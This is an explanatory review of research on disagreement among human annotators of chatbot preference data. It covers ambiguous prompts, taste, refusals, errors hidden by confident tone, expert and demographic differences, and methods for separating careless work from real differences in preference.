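| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
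| Refusal for safety | Rejecting physical discipline of pets, or listing ways to do it | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | Declining to solve a garbled sum, or guessing what it means | 4% | 4% |
| One response refuses | Declining to help design a game about overthrowing the US government, or helping | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |

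Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table supports this, since errors contributed to disagreement in at most a quarter of the divisive pairs. But the researchers interpreted the causes themselves and did not always agree on them. When three of them separately assigned causes to 50 more pairs from each dataset, their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Also, a visible difference in length doesn't prove that length decided anyone's choice.

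### Requests with more than one meaning

One user in HelpSteer2 wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a widely used database program. One response introduced itself as a robust and scalable server. The other displayed a command prompt, ready for input. Two people could understand the request correctly and still disagree, since someone who wanted to practise database commands would prefer the command prompt, while someone who expected a description might prefer the introduction.

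A chatbot could also ask what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues found that model judges penalise chatbots for this, because the judges consistently pick a winner on divisive items. Reward models also predicted about as strong a preference on divisive pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even after training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. The researchers then built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, and it was better at recognising divisive pairs.

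Rewriting vague prompts would remove this cause of disagreement but make the test less realistic, because real users often write vague requests.

### Length, format and taste

The longer reply about the necklace listed considerations, starting with style. The shorter one said that the choice depended on the recipient's taste. Suppose our imagined annotators, Priya and Tom, both give the long reply 9 out of 10 for detail and 4 for ease of reading, and the short reply 5 and 8. If Priya gives detail 70% of the weight, the long reply wins by 7.5 to 5.9. If Tom gives detail 30%, the short reply wins by 7.1 to 5.5.

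With these scores, the preferred response changes when the weight on detail passes 50%. Two annotators who gave detail weights of 49% and 51% would prefer different responses, even though their priorities were almost the same.

Earlier research found that annotators favour longer responses on average, but they can still often disagree about length. If 60% of annotators prefer the longer reply to each question, a model that writes long replies will win most comparisons, even though 40% prefer the shorter reply.

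The technical level an annotator prefers depends on the reader they have in mind. One user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and asked what it meant. Only one of the two responses mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. An annotator who knows some physics may find the simpler response thin, while another may think that naming the interpretation would only confuse the user.

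Instructions can settle some of these questions, for example by telling annotators to choose the shorter of two equally complete replies. But it is hard to imagine a useful rule for choosing between two recipes written as nonsense verse.

Accuracy may affect annotators' preferences less than researchers expect, even though it seems less like a matter of taste. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts and another group rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, either because the annotators didn't mind them or didn't notice them.

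### Many good responses to one request

Some requests have so many good answers that annotators can easily differ over which is best. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of responses to 50 such requests: 18,750 ratings of single responses and 12,500 choices between two responses. Each response and each pair received judgements from 25 people, rather than the usual three to five.

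Annotators often disagreed about which response was better. On some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options, while other pairs had a clear favourite. Three or four votes would often be too few to distinguish an even split from a clear preference, and even with 25 votes, a vote share near one half has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Careful annotators may also disagree because different models give similar responses. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers compared time to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. An annotator may therefore have to choose between two responses that use the same metaphor. Earlier, Dettmers and colleagues found that agreement fell when both chatbots were strong.

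The researchers then compared the human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The scores matched the average human ratings less well when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a judge may do well on the full set mainly by recognising bad responses. Its correlation with human ratings will then fall when the remaining responses are all about equally good, even if its judgement is no worse.

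One of their measures of disagreement also mixes two different situations. It subtracts the larger number of votes, plus half the ties, from the total:

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + ½ × ties) / all votes

If 12 people prefer one response, 8 prefer the other and 5 call a tie, each tie counts as half a vote for each response, so disagreement is 1 − 14.5/25 = 0.42. The maximum is 0.5, which an even split would approach. If all 25 people called a tie, they would also score 0.5, although they agreed completely. Jiang and colleagues report that their findings held when they selected the items in other ways.

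If people rate two metaphors equally on average but a reward model scores one much higher, training will push the language model towards that metaphor for no good reason.

### The item, the person and the task

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, examined whether disagreement comes mainly from the item, the annotator or the way the question is asked. They took 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three computer science students annotated the items after an hour of training. The instructions left "quality" undefined to encourage different interpretations.

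Two students judged each item in two ways. In one task, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response and said whether it was a little or much better, or they chose neither. They did the tasks at different times, with the items in a different order.

| | Separate ratings | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two students had the same preference | 54% | 59% |
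| Same preference, or at least one had none | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

When annotators rate responses separately, the response with the higher rating counts as the preferred one. Agreement was about the same for separate ratings and direct choices, so the study does not support the common belief that direct choices are more reliable.

The two students disagreed most on different items in the two tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when the students' scores were at least three points apart, and the sets of ambiguous items in the two tasks overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that few items are ambiguous under all conditions, and that the task matters more than the item.

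That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Nobody repeated the same task, so a change in the answers could reflect either the new format or ordinary inconsistency. The students' direct choices matched the preferences implied by their own ratings 60% of the time. That is not much lower than the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* for people who repeated an identical comparison after three days. With only two students per item, a large disagreement could also occur by chance. The 25 votes per pair in *Artificial Hivemind* show more reliably that some items divide people much more than others.

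Dsouza and Kovatchev tested the effect of the choice of annotator by comparing students with language models, rather than comparing different groups of people. The models usually agreed with each other more than the students did, and they disagreed about different items. When the researchers inferred preferences from the probability each model assigned to the two responses, the overlap between the items that divided models and those that divided students was below 0.07. Disagreement among these models therefore poorly predicted which items would divide people, although all the models were small and larger ones might do better.

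### Refusals

In one conversation from Anthropic's data, a user asked how to steal a car and, after two warnings that this was illegal, said they didn't care. One response repeated that stealing cars was illegal and dangerous, then suggested using Uber or Lyft. The other said that the law existed for a reason and that everybody would be better off if people followed it. Neither response helped with the theft, but one annotator could find the suggestion more useful while another could think the user needed to hear the moral argument.

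Both responses refused in 20% of the divisive pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined in MultiPref, while one refused and the other complied in only 5%. In HelpSteer2, none of the divisive pairs contained two refusals. This difference between the datasets probably reflects their prompts at least as much as their annotators, since annotators can disagree about refusals only if the prompts lead models to refuse.

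Annotators rarely have trouble recognising a refusal. When Hosking and colleagues asked whether a response had refused a reasonable request, agreement (Gwet's AC1) was 0.94, compared with 0.64 for whether it contained a factual error. Their prompts were mostly harmless, such as requests for summaries and product descriptions, so annotators had little reason to disagree about whether a refusal was justified. Two people comparing responses to the question about disciplining pets can agree that one response refuses but disagree about whether it should.

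A company can resolve disagreements between annotators by writing a policy, such as refusing any request that some users would consider unsafe, and telling them to apply it. Agreement should then rise, but the labels would record how well each response followed the policy rather than which response people preferred.

### Mistakes that only some annotators notice

The number theory question in HelpSteer2 asked for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo *n*. One response named the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who knows the subject would reject this immediately, but one who doesn't could be persuaded by the famous name and fluent explanation.

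Everyday subjects can cause the same difficulty. When Hosking and colleagues asked a model how to make sloe gin, its recipe called for "sloes (prune plums)". Sloes are the fruit of the blackthorn, not prune plums, but many readers would have no reason to question the recipe.

Hosking and colleagues suspected that a confident tone makes such mistakes harder to notice. They instructed models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then marked errors without seeing these instructions. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true rates. The table shows how many percentage points the error rates reported by crowdworkers fell below the researchers' estimates.

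| Instruction to the model | Factual errors | Misrepresenting the request |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| No instruction about tone | 16.2 | 10.6 |
| Answer assertively | 22.3 | 16.9 |

Crowdworkers missed errors under every instruction, and missed the most in assertive responses. They were probably reading the responses, because more than 97% of the time in the first experiment, they gave a lower rating to a response written for a different prompt.

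The comparison has some weaknesses. The authors expected a particular result and acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, so there was less to get wrong. Still, the gap between the assertive responses and those with no instruction about tone is hard to explain this way.

More assertive responses also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This does not show that tone caused the higher ratings, because better responses may sound more confident.

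### How a shared bias raises agreement

Suppose one response makes a false claim confidently and the other gives the correct answer with some hesitation. Annotators who notice the error choose the correct response, and everyone else chooses the confident one.

| Annotators who miss the error | Two annotators agree | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
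| 80% | 68% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

If nearly all annotators trust a confident but incorrect response, agreement is high and the labels are wrong. Agreement is lowest when half of them believe the response. A group in which some people are more easily persuaded than others will therefore disagree more than a group in which everyone is equally gullible.

An improvement in annotators' accuracy can look like a failure if it lowers agreement. If training reduced the share who missed an error from 80% to 50%, the proportion of correct labels would rise from 20% to 50%, but agreement would fall from 68% to 50%. A researcher who kept only high-agreement items would keep this one before the training and discard it afterward. Similarly, removing annotators who often disagreed with the majority could remove the few who had noticed the error.

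### When experts disagree

Hiring experts should help with errors that only experts can see, but may not help when experts have different ideas of a good response. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses to invented messages about mental health, on subjects from suicidal thoughts to ADHD. The responses came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written each response.

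The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and discussing practice examples. They then separately rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. By convention, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor.

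| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Severity of possible harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Clarity about the AI's limits | 0.087 | −0.203 |

Agreement was poor on all eight factors. The psychiatrists also differed more on responses about suicidal thoughts than on those about ADHD, with an average deviation of 0.60 points compared with 0.46. That difference was statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

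Interviews afterwards suggested why the experts disagreed. Expert A put safety first and began each assessment by asking, "could this hurt someone?" Expert B wanted responses that would encourage people to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually cannot know.

These views led to very different ratings for clarity about the AI's limits. Expert C gave a high rating only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, so 332 of the 360 responses got a 2. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Expert A rated 4.

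The negative alpha seems to result from Expert C giving almost every response the same low score. Two experts' ratings of one response therefore usually differed more than two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool, which is enough to make alpha negative even if nobody ranked the responses in the opposite order. This explanation is simpler than that of Jafari and colleagues, who describe the negative alpha as a sign that when one expert scored a response high, the others scored it low.

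Much of this disagreement would disappear in pairwise comparisons. If Expert A gives two responses a 4 and a 3 and Expert C gives both a 2, Expert A has a preference and Expert C has none. They would pick opposite winners only if they ranked the responses in opposite orders. That could easily happen with a cautious referral to a crisis line and a warmer reply that keeps the person talking, but the experts in the study did not make such choices.

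The study also had only one psychiatrist for each point of view, so it cannot distinguish the effect of a professional philosophy from that of a personal habit. It does show that similar training and shared instructions were not enough to produce agreement. Averaging the three experts' scores would produce a standard that none of them holds.

### Culture, background and values

People also differ in what they want an AI to be like. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries rated the importance of various qualities on a slider from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. The importance of an AI reflecting their values averaged only 54, with a standard deviation of 26. If those ratings followed a normal curve, about one person in six would give a rating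 above 80 and another one in six would give a rating below 28.

These statements are about AI in general, and they correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing particular responses. But they suggest that two careful annotators could agree on how important facts are and still judge a reply about abortion or religion very differently.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) examined differences between groups of annotators by collecting an unusually large number of judgements on each conversation in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States judged the chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgements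 per conversation. An in-house expert's label differed from the majority's on 34% of the conversations, usually with the expert calling the conversation unsafe and the majority calling it safe.

In one exchange, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied enthusiastically that it would be there when they returned. Of 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of the 23 Black annotators did, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators, and suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

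The gap of 34 percentage points is large, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 60 points, and the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration. Background also explains only part of the disagreement, because annotators often disagreed with others in their own group. At these rates, a Black and a White annotator would agree about whether the reply was unsafe 44% of the time, compared with 58% for two Black annotators and 54% for two White annotators.

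Across the full dataset of 1,340 conversations and 252 annotators, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone, but combinations of the two mattered more. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to have safety concerns.

The seriousness of the content also affected groups differently. Among women, the estimated chance that an Indigenous annotator would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for those they considered extreme. For White annotators, it rose by only 11 percentage points. The dataset had just ten Indigenous annotators, from very different communities, so this estimate could change a lot with more annotators. The paper also reports a strong effect of age but is inconsistent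 about whether older or younger people gave more "unsafe" labels.

The measured characteristics, which included the phase of data collection as well as demographics, explained about 28% of the variation, or about 30% when the analysis allowed for combinations such as race and gender. Recruiting a more varied group is therefore worthwhile, but knowing someone's age, race and gender is not enough to predict their answers reliably. These were safety judgements on provocative conversations, so the differences might be smaller for a parenting question or a recipe.

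### Different choices, both acceptable

Two annotators could prefer different responses while accepting that both are reasonable. For example, if a user asks when Malaysia became independent, one response might say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that a forced choice conceals annotators' acceptance of both answers, because the data will always contain a winner, whether or not anyone objected to the other response.

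One study asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, work and language. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants separately marked each response as acceptable or not, with the option to accept all or none. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority. Picking a single winner on any of those prompts would have discarded a response with majority support.

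The 79% shows that people are often willing to accept more than one response, but it is not evidence that they agree about which ones are acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses. If they had accepted the same share at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support.

The figures for individual participants support the central argument better. Participants accepted more than one of the three responses in 225 of 321 cases (70%), and they accepted both responses in 41% of the possible pairs. A forced choice would have made one response in each of these pairs the loser, and a reward model would have learned to score it lower.

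A tie option would help only partly, because someone can find both responses acceptable and still like one better. Chua and colleagues did not ask participants which response they preferred, so they could not measure how often people with different preferences would have accepted each other's choice. The Tülu evaluation by Wang, Ivison and colleagues asked annotators both whether each response was acceptable and which was better, and they appeared to agree more about acceptability.

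These disagreements have different consequences for someone building a chatbot. If Priya prefers the list of ideas for the worried parent and Tom prefers the short reply, but each would be content with the other's choice, either response will satisfy both. If Tom finds the list unacceptable, a chatbot that always follows the majority may never give him a response he can accept.

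## Separating careless answers, unclear instructions and real differences

Suppose Mei and Jonas, the two imagined researchers, find that crowdworkers agree with each other on only 68% of chatbot comparisons. They would have to replace workers if some barely read the responses, rewrite the instructions if people understood them differently, or accept the disagreement as a finding if people wanted different things from a chatbot. They can't identify the cause from the agreement rate alone, but each cause should produce a different pattern in the data.

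| Cause | On easy items | After clearer instructions | When the same people judge again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless work | Workers still disagree | Little changes | Careless workers contradict themselves |
| Unclear instructions | Most people agree | Agreement rises | Most people repeat their answers |
| Real differences | Most people agree | Little changes, unless a new rule overrides preferences | Most people repeat their answers |

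No single test separates all three causes, and most datasets contain a mixture of them.

### Easy items

An easy item is one that everyone who reads it should answer the same way. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people rated how similar two responses were, and some pairs were identical. A worker who calls identical responses different has probably not read them. In a preference task, researchers can create an easy item by pairing a good response with one written for another prompt.

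A few items with known answers are not enough to tell careless workers from careful ones. If workers must get five out of five right, about 3% of those who toss a coin will pass, but only 77% of careful workers who get one item in 20 wrong will. With ten items and one mistake allowed, about 1% of the coin-tossers and 91% of these careful workers would pass.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares how language models, researchers and crowdworkers label easy and hard texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean repeated yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a campaign message attacked an opponent. Thirteen language models and the three researchers themselves labelled 100 texts per study, using the same written rules. The researchers were PhD students with a background in political science but no training for these particular tasks,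 and they did not discuss difficult cases. They also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study: the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least.

For two of the studies, five subject specialists labelled the same 20 texts as the crowdworkers. The table shows how often two people from the same group agreed.

| Group | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
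|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| The three coders | 93% | 60% |
| Crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |

Crowdworkers disagreed even on the texts that specialists found easy, as would be expected if some of them were careless. If the careless ones guessed at random and the rest agreed as often as the specialists, about half of the crowdworkers would have to be guessing to produce the 60% agreement.

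But these workers had passed attention checks, and one of the two tasks asked whether speeches at the United Nations presented climate change as a security issue. Someone could read a speech carefully and still not grasp that distinction. Failing easy items is a good reason to distrust a worker's labels, but it doesn't prove the worker was careless.

The results from all 14 studies also suggest that many workers were reading the texts. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement on each text as roughly the chance that two workers would give it different labels. Disagreement averaged 0.24 on the texts where models agreed most and 0.38 where they agreed least. If everyone had been guessing, there would have been no such difference.

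Some careless workers can pass an easy test. If the better response in every test pair is also the longer one, a worker who always picks the longer response will get full marks, and so will a worker who pastes each pair into a chatbot.

### Items that divide everyone

Nakamura and colleagues set aside one coder at a time and measured how often the models matched that coder. In the seven studies where coders agreed most, the models matched the set-aside coder on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed, but on 66% of those where they disagreed. In the other seven studies, the figure fell from 81% to 65%. These drops suggest that the disagreements were not all occasional slips, because slips alone would not make a disputed text harder than any other for a third coder or a model.

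This is good evidence that some texts are harder than others for both people and models. Average alphas with the coders on the 20-text samples were low, at 0.20 for crowdworkers and 0.33 for models, partly because the researchers deliberately chose many hard texts.

Annotators can disagree about a text because the instructions are unclear or because the text has more than one reasonable reading. Researchers can rewrite the instructions to find out which. In one of the 14 tasks, annotators decided whether advice to US leaders during Cold War crises discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The researchers added clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include, and guidance for mixed cases.

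| Who labelled the texts | Alpha with the original rules | Alpha with the revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Three coders | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Crowdworkers, in two separate groups | 0.05 | 0.36 |

The coders were relabelling texts they had already seen, using rules from their own team, so some improvement was likely anyway. The crowd result is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned each worker to one version of the rules, but the two groups had only 10 and 12 people. Agreement with the coders rose from 60% to 66%, which was not statistically significant.

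Agreement may rise because people are following a new rule that overrides their preferences, so a rise doesn't prove that the original disagreement was a misunderstanding. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own field, where forcing every unclear text into one category may raise agreement but make the labels less valid. Mei and Jonas could ask workers both which response fits the rules and which one they would rather receive. If agreement rises only on the question about the rules, people still want different things.

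The test can also fail in the other direction, because a rewrite may be bad. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer, more detailed rules, and hurried workers might too.

These were classification tasks, and clearer definitions may do less to resolve disagreements about preferences. The models may also be worse at identifying which preference items people disagree on. When Dsouza and Kovatchev studied preferences, the items their small language models disagreed on barely overlapped with those students disagreed on.

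### Judging the same item twice

An 80% vote for the longer response, which corresponds to 68% agreement between two people, could come from at least three different situations.

| Situation | Two people agree | One person gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the longer response four times in five | 68% | 68% |
| 60% always pick it and 40% toss a coin | 68% | 80% |
| 80% always pick it and 20% always pick the other | 68% | 100% |

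If each person has a fixed probability of choosing the longer response and answers independently each time, then

agreement with oneself − agreement between people = 2 × (variance of those probabilities across people)

A gap between the two rates therefore shows that people differ from each other, but not necessarily in taste, because coin-tossers also differ from careful workers. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to check how often each person repeats their own answers. In the second situation, some people repeat all their answers and others repeat only half, while in the third everybody repeats every answer.

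In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), the scores that different people gave to pictures had a correlation of 0.673. When people scored pictures again after five months, the correlation with their own earlier scores was 0.788. The higher second figure suggests some lasting differences between people, but much of the disagreement would have remained without those differences, because people's own scores also changed.

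### Are similar prompts a fair test?

Few preference datasets deliberately show the same person an item twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched existing datasets for cases where one person had judged similar prompts, to find out whether people had any stable preference to report. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion and were answering only to be cooperative.

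The main analysis used PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. The researchers counted two prompts as similar if a program that compared their meaning scored them at least 0.90 out of 1. They called an annotator inconsistent on a pair of similar prompts if the annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of such pairs, and the researchers concluded that inconsistency was routine rather than the fault of a few unreliable people.

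That conclusion is too strong, because the test matched prompts, but annotators were scoring responses. If one model answers a question well and another answers it badly, a careful annotator should give them different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs the researchers list, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses.

The overall rate of inconsistency also barely changed with the similarity of the prompts. It was 54.0% when the required similarity was 0.60 and 54.8% when the prompts had to be identical. If unstable opinions about similar requests were the main cause, scores should have been more consistent for identical prompts than for loosely related ones. This suggests that something else, probably differences between the responses, produced much of the variation.

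The totals are also hard to reconcile. One table in the paper gives 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20%, while another gives 24,138 out of 43,933, or 55%, at the same similarity threshold. The median of 56.4% is much closer to the 55% figure.

The strictest comparison is more convincing. In 44 cases, the same person gave clearly different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One annotator saw "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model.

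Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 to people having no real preference, 14 to people forming one on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. They sorted them partly by whether they could imagine a reasonable preference about the content, which helps explain why every greeting ended up in the first group. The annotators were also scoring turns within whole conversations, where the same words may be more welcome at one point than at another.

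The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases show that large changes happen but not how often. Calculating a rate would also require the number of identical repeats that received similar scores. A lower score on a bad day also doesn't necessarily change which response someone prefers.

The researchers also tested whether wording affected ratings, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Both prompts in one pair asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while defeating its safety systems, and one person rated the first 100 and the second 0. But only the first mentioned ignoring alarms, and its average rating was 15 points higher, so some annotators may have seen a real difference.

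Removing people who appear inconsistent can change the results. PluriHarms measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to their ratings overall. People who varied less within themes rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and keeping only these people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper interpreted this as a bias towards leniency among inconsistent annotators. But someone who considers some privacy questions dangerous and others harmless will also vary within that theme, so this filter could remove people for making careful distinctions.

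### A better repeat test

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, in a later session where possible and with at least 20 other items in between so that people are less likely to remember their answers. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For a task with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add 500 labels and cost $250.

If Mei and Jonas repeat 20 items, they could require a worker to make the same choice on at least 15. A worker who chose at random would pass only 2% of the time, and a careful worker who repeats 80% of choices would pass about 80% of the time. But on near ties, even a careful worker might repeat only 60% of choices, and would pass just 13% of the time. Mei and Jonas should therefore repeat items on which the worker expressed a strong preference, or they will mistake weak preferences for careless work.

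Researchers should also swap the order of the two responses when they repeat an item, because a worker who always picks A will then choose a different response the second time. This won't catch a worker who always picks the longer response, so the easy items should include some where the longer response is plainly worse.

An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "practical" will answer consistently, so repeating questions cannot separate this misunderstanding from a real difference. Asking for reasons can help. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled how one sentence related to another and explained their labels. They then judged whether their own and each other's explanations supported the labels. The 500 items had an average of 1.50 different labels each after annotators checked their own work, and 1.28 after they checked each other's. Some of the original variation was error,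 but some remained after both checks.

This is harder with preferences, since Priya may reject Tom's reason only because she wants something different. Tom himself can reject it if he sees that he misread a response, much as the teachers in the story-rating study by Karpinska and colleagues dropped some disagreements on a second reading.

### Estimating each worker's reliability

Researchers can also estimate workers' reliability from ordinary labels, without easy items or repeats. The best-known method, from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, assumes that each item has an unobserved correct answer and estimates those answers and the workers' accuracy together.

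Suppose Priya, Tom and Ana judge 100 items, with no ties. All three agree on 45. Priya is alone in her choice on 13, Tom on 21 and Ana on 21. A simplified version of the method, with one accuracy figure per worker and A and B equally likely to be correct, works like this:

1. Treat the majority answer on each item as correct for now.
2. Calculate how often each worker matches it. Priya does so on 87% of items, and Tom and Ana on 79% each.
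3. Use these figures to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct. When Priya disagrees with the other two, the odds that she is right are (0.87/0.13) × (0.21/0.79)² = 0.47, a probability of 32%.
4. Recalculate each worker's accuracy, counting each answer according to its probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

| Stage | Priya's accuracy | Tom's and Ana's accuracy | Chance that Priya is right when alone |
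|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| After one update | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| Final estimate | 90% | 70% | 62% |

By the end, the method chooses Priya's answer even when the other two both disagree with her. She agrees with each of them on 66 items, while they agree with each other on only 58, which suggests that they make more mistakes than she does. The full version estimates separate error rates for each correct answer, so it can detect a worker who marks too many items as ties.

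In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) compared six models of this general kind. Some allowed for item difficulty, and some pooled information across workers, which helps when each person has labelled only a few items. They used four datasets with different amounts of random answering to test how well the models recovered known labels, predicted new ones, described annotators and identified hard items. They note that such models had already proved better than majority votes and agreement coefficients at finding correct labels, unreliable workers and difficult items. However, preference data usually lacks known labels.

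### When a minority looks like an error

A model that assumes one correct answer can rate workers as inaccurate when they only have different preferences. Suppose three careful workers always prefer a detailed list and two always prefer a short reply. Half of the items offer this choice, and all five workers agree on the other half. The model will estimate that the three workers are right 100% of the time and the other two 50% of the time, the same as someone tossing a coin, so it will give the two workers' votes no weight.

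If every item offered a choice between a list and a short reply, the model would estimate the two workers' accuracy as near zero and count their votes for the short reply as evidence that the list was correct.

Before removing workers with low estimated accuracy, researchers should check whether those workers agree with each other. Two workers who answer at random would agree on about half the items, while two who always choose the shorter reply would agree on all of them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses such patterns to separate difficult items from lasting differences between annotators. In its case study, certain pairs of annotators consistently sided with or against each other, which random mistakes would not produce. People who share a misunderstanding could also form such groups, so the test works best when researchers also examine the annotators' reasons.

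Some models let each person have a separate correct answer. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes one that estimates how every person would rate every item, then treats the collected labels as imperfect reports of those opinions. This protects minority views better, but it needs enough labels from each person to tell an unusual preference from a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues also object that the person may have no preference for the model to find.

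### One rule or many opinions

After dealing with careless work, researchers must decide how much of the remaining disagreement to remove. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) argue that the answer should depend on the dataset's purpose. In prescriptive annotation, researchers discourage personal judgement so that they can train a model to apply one belief consistently. In descriptive annotation, they encourage it so that they can study different beliefs. Röttger and colleagues want researchers to choose one approach openly, because a dataset that mixes them has no clear use.

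| What the researchers want | Suitable approach | What low agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that follows a company's refusal policy | Prescriptive | The policy or the training is unclear |
| A count of responses that contain false claims | Prescriptive | Annotators need better rules or more expertise |
| An estimate of which model users prefer | Descriptive | Users may be divided |
| A chatbot that adapts to different users | Descriptive | There may be preferences worth modelling separately |

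Nakamura and colleagues advise researchers to keep revising the instructions until further clarification no longer resolves disagreements. This makes sense when a research team has a definite concept in mind and wants others to apply it the same way.

Kraus and Kroll also favour clear instructions, along with practice rounds, short tasks and small pilot studies. After a pilot, they would look for the cause of each disagreement and fix problems with the task design or ambiguous instructions, but leave differences in personal judgement alone. They warn against strict rules everywhere, because rigid definitions can interfere with the ordinary understanding that makes people's judgements worth collecting.

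Perspectivists go further and want to keep every individual label. They argue that no answer to a subjective question is more correct than another, so a majority label throws away information. If five people split 3–2, the majority label records only which response won. Training a reward model on the 60% vote share instead teaches it to score that response just 0.4 points higher, under the usual formula.

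Kraus and Kroll object that some disagreement is always noise, even on subjective questions. Suppose 90% of careful workers prefer a response, but 40% of all workers are guessing. The vote share will be 74%, and the response will look more controversial than it is. However, researchers can keep individual labels without trusting all of them. They can exclude a worker who fails the easy items from the analysis and still publish that person's answers.

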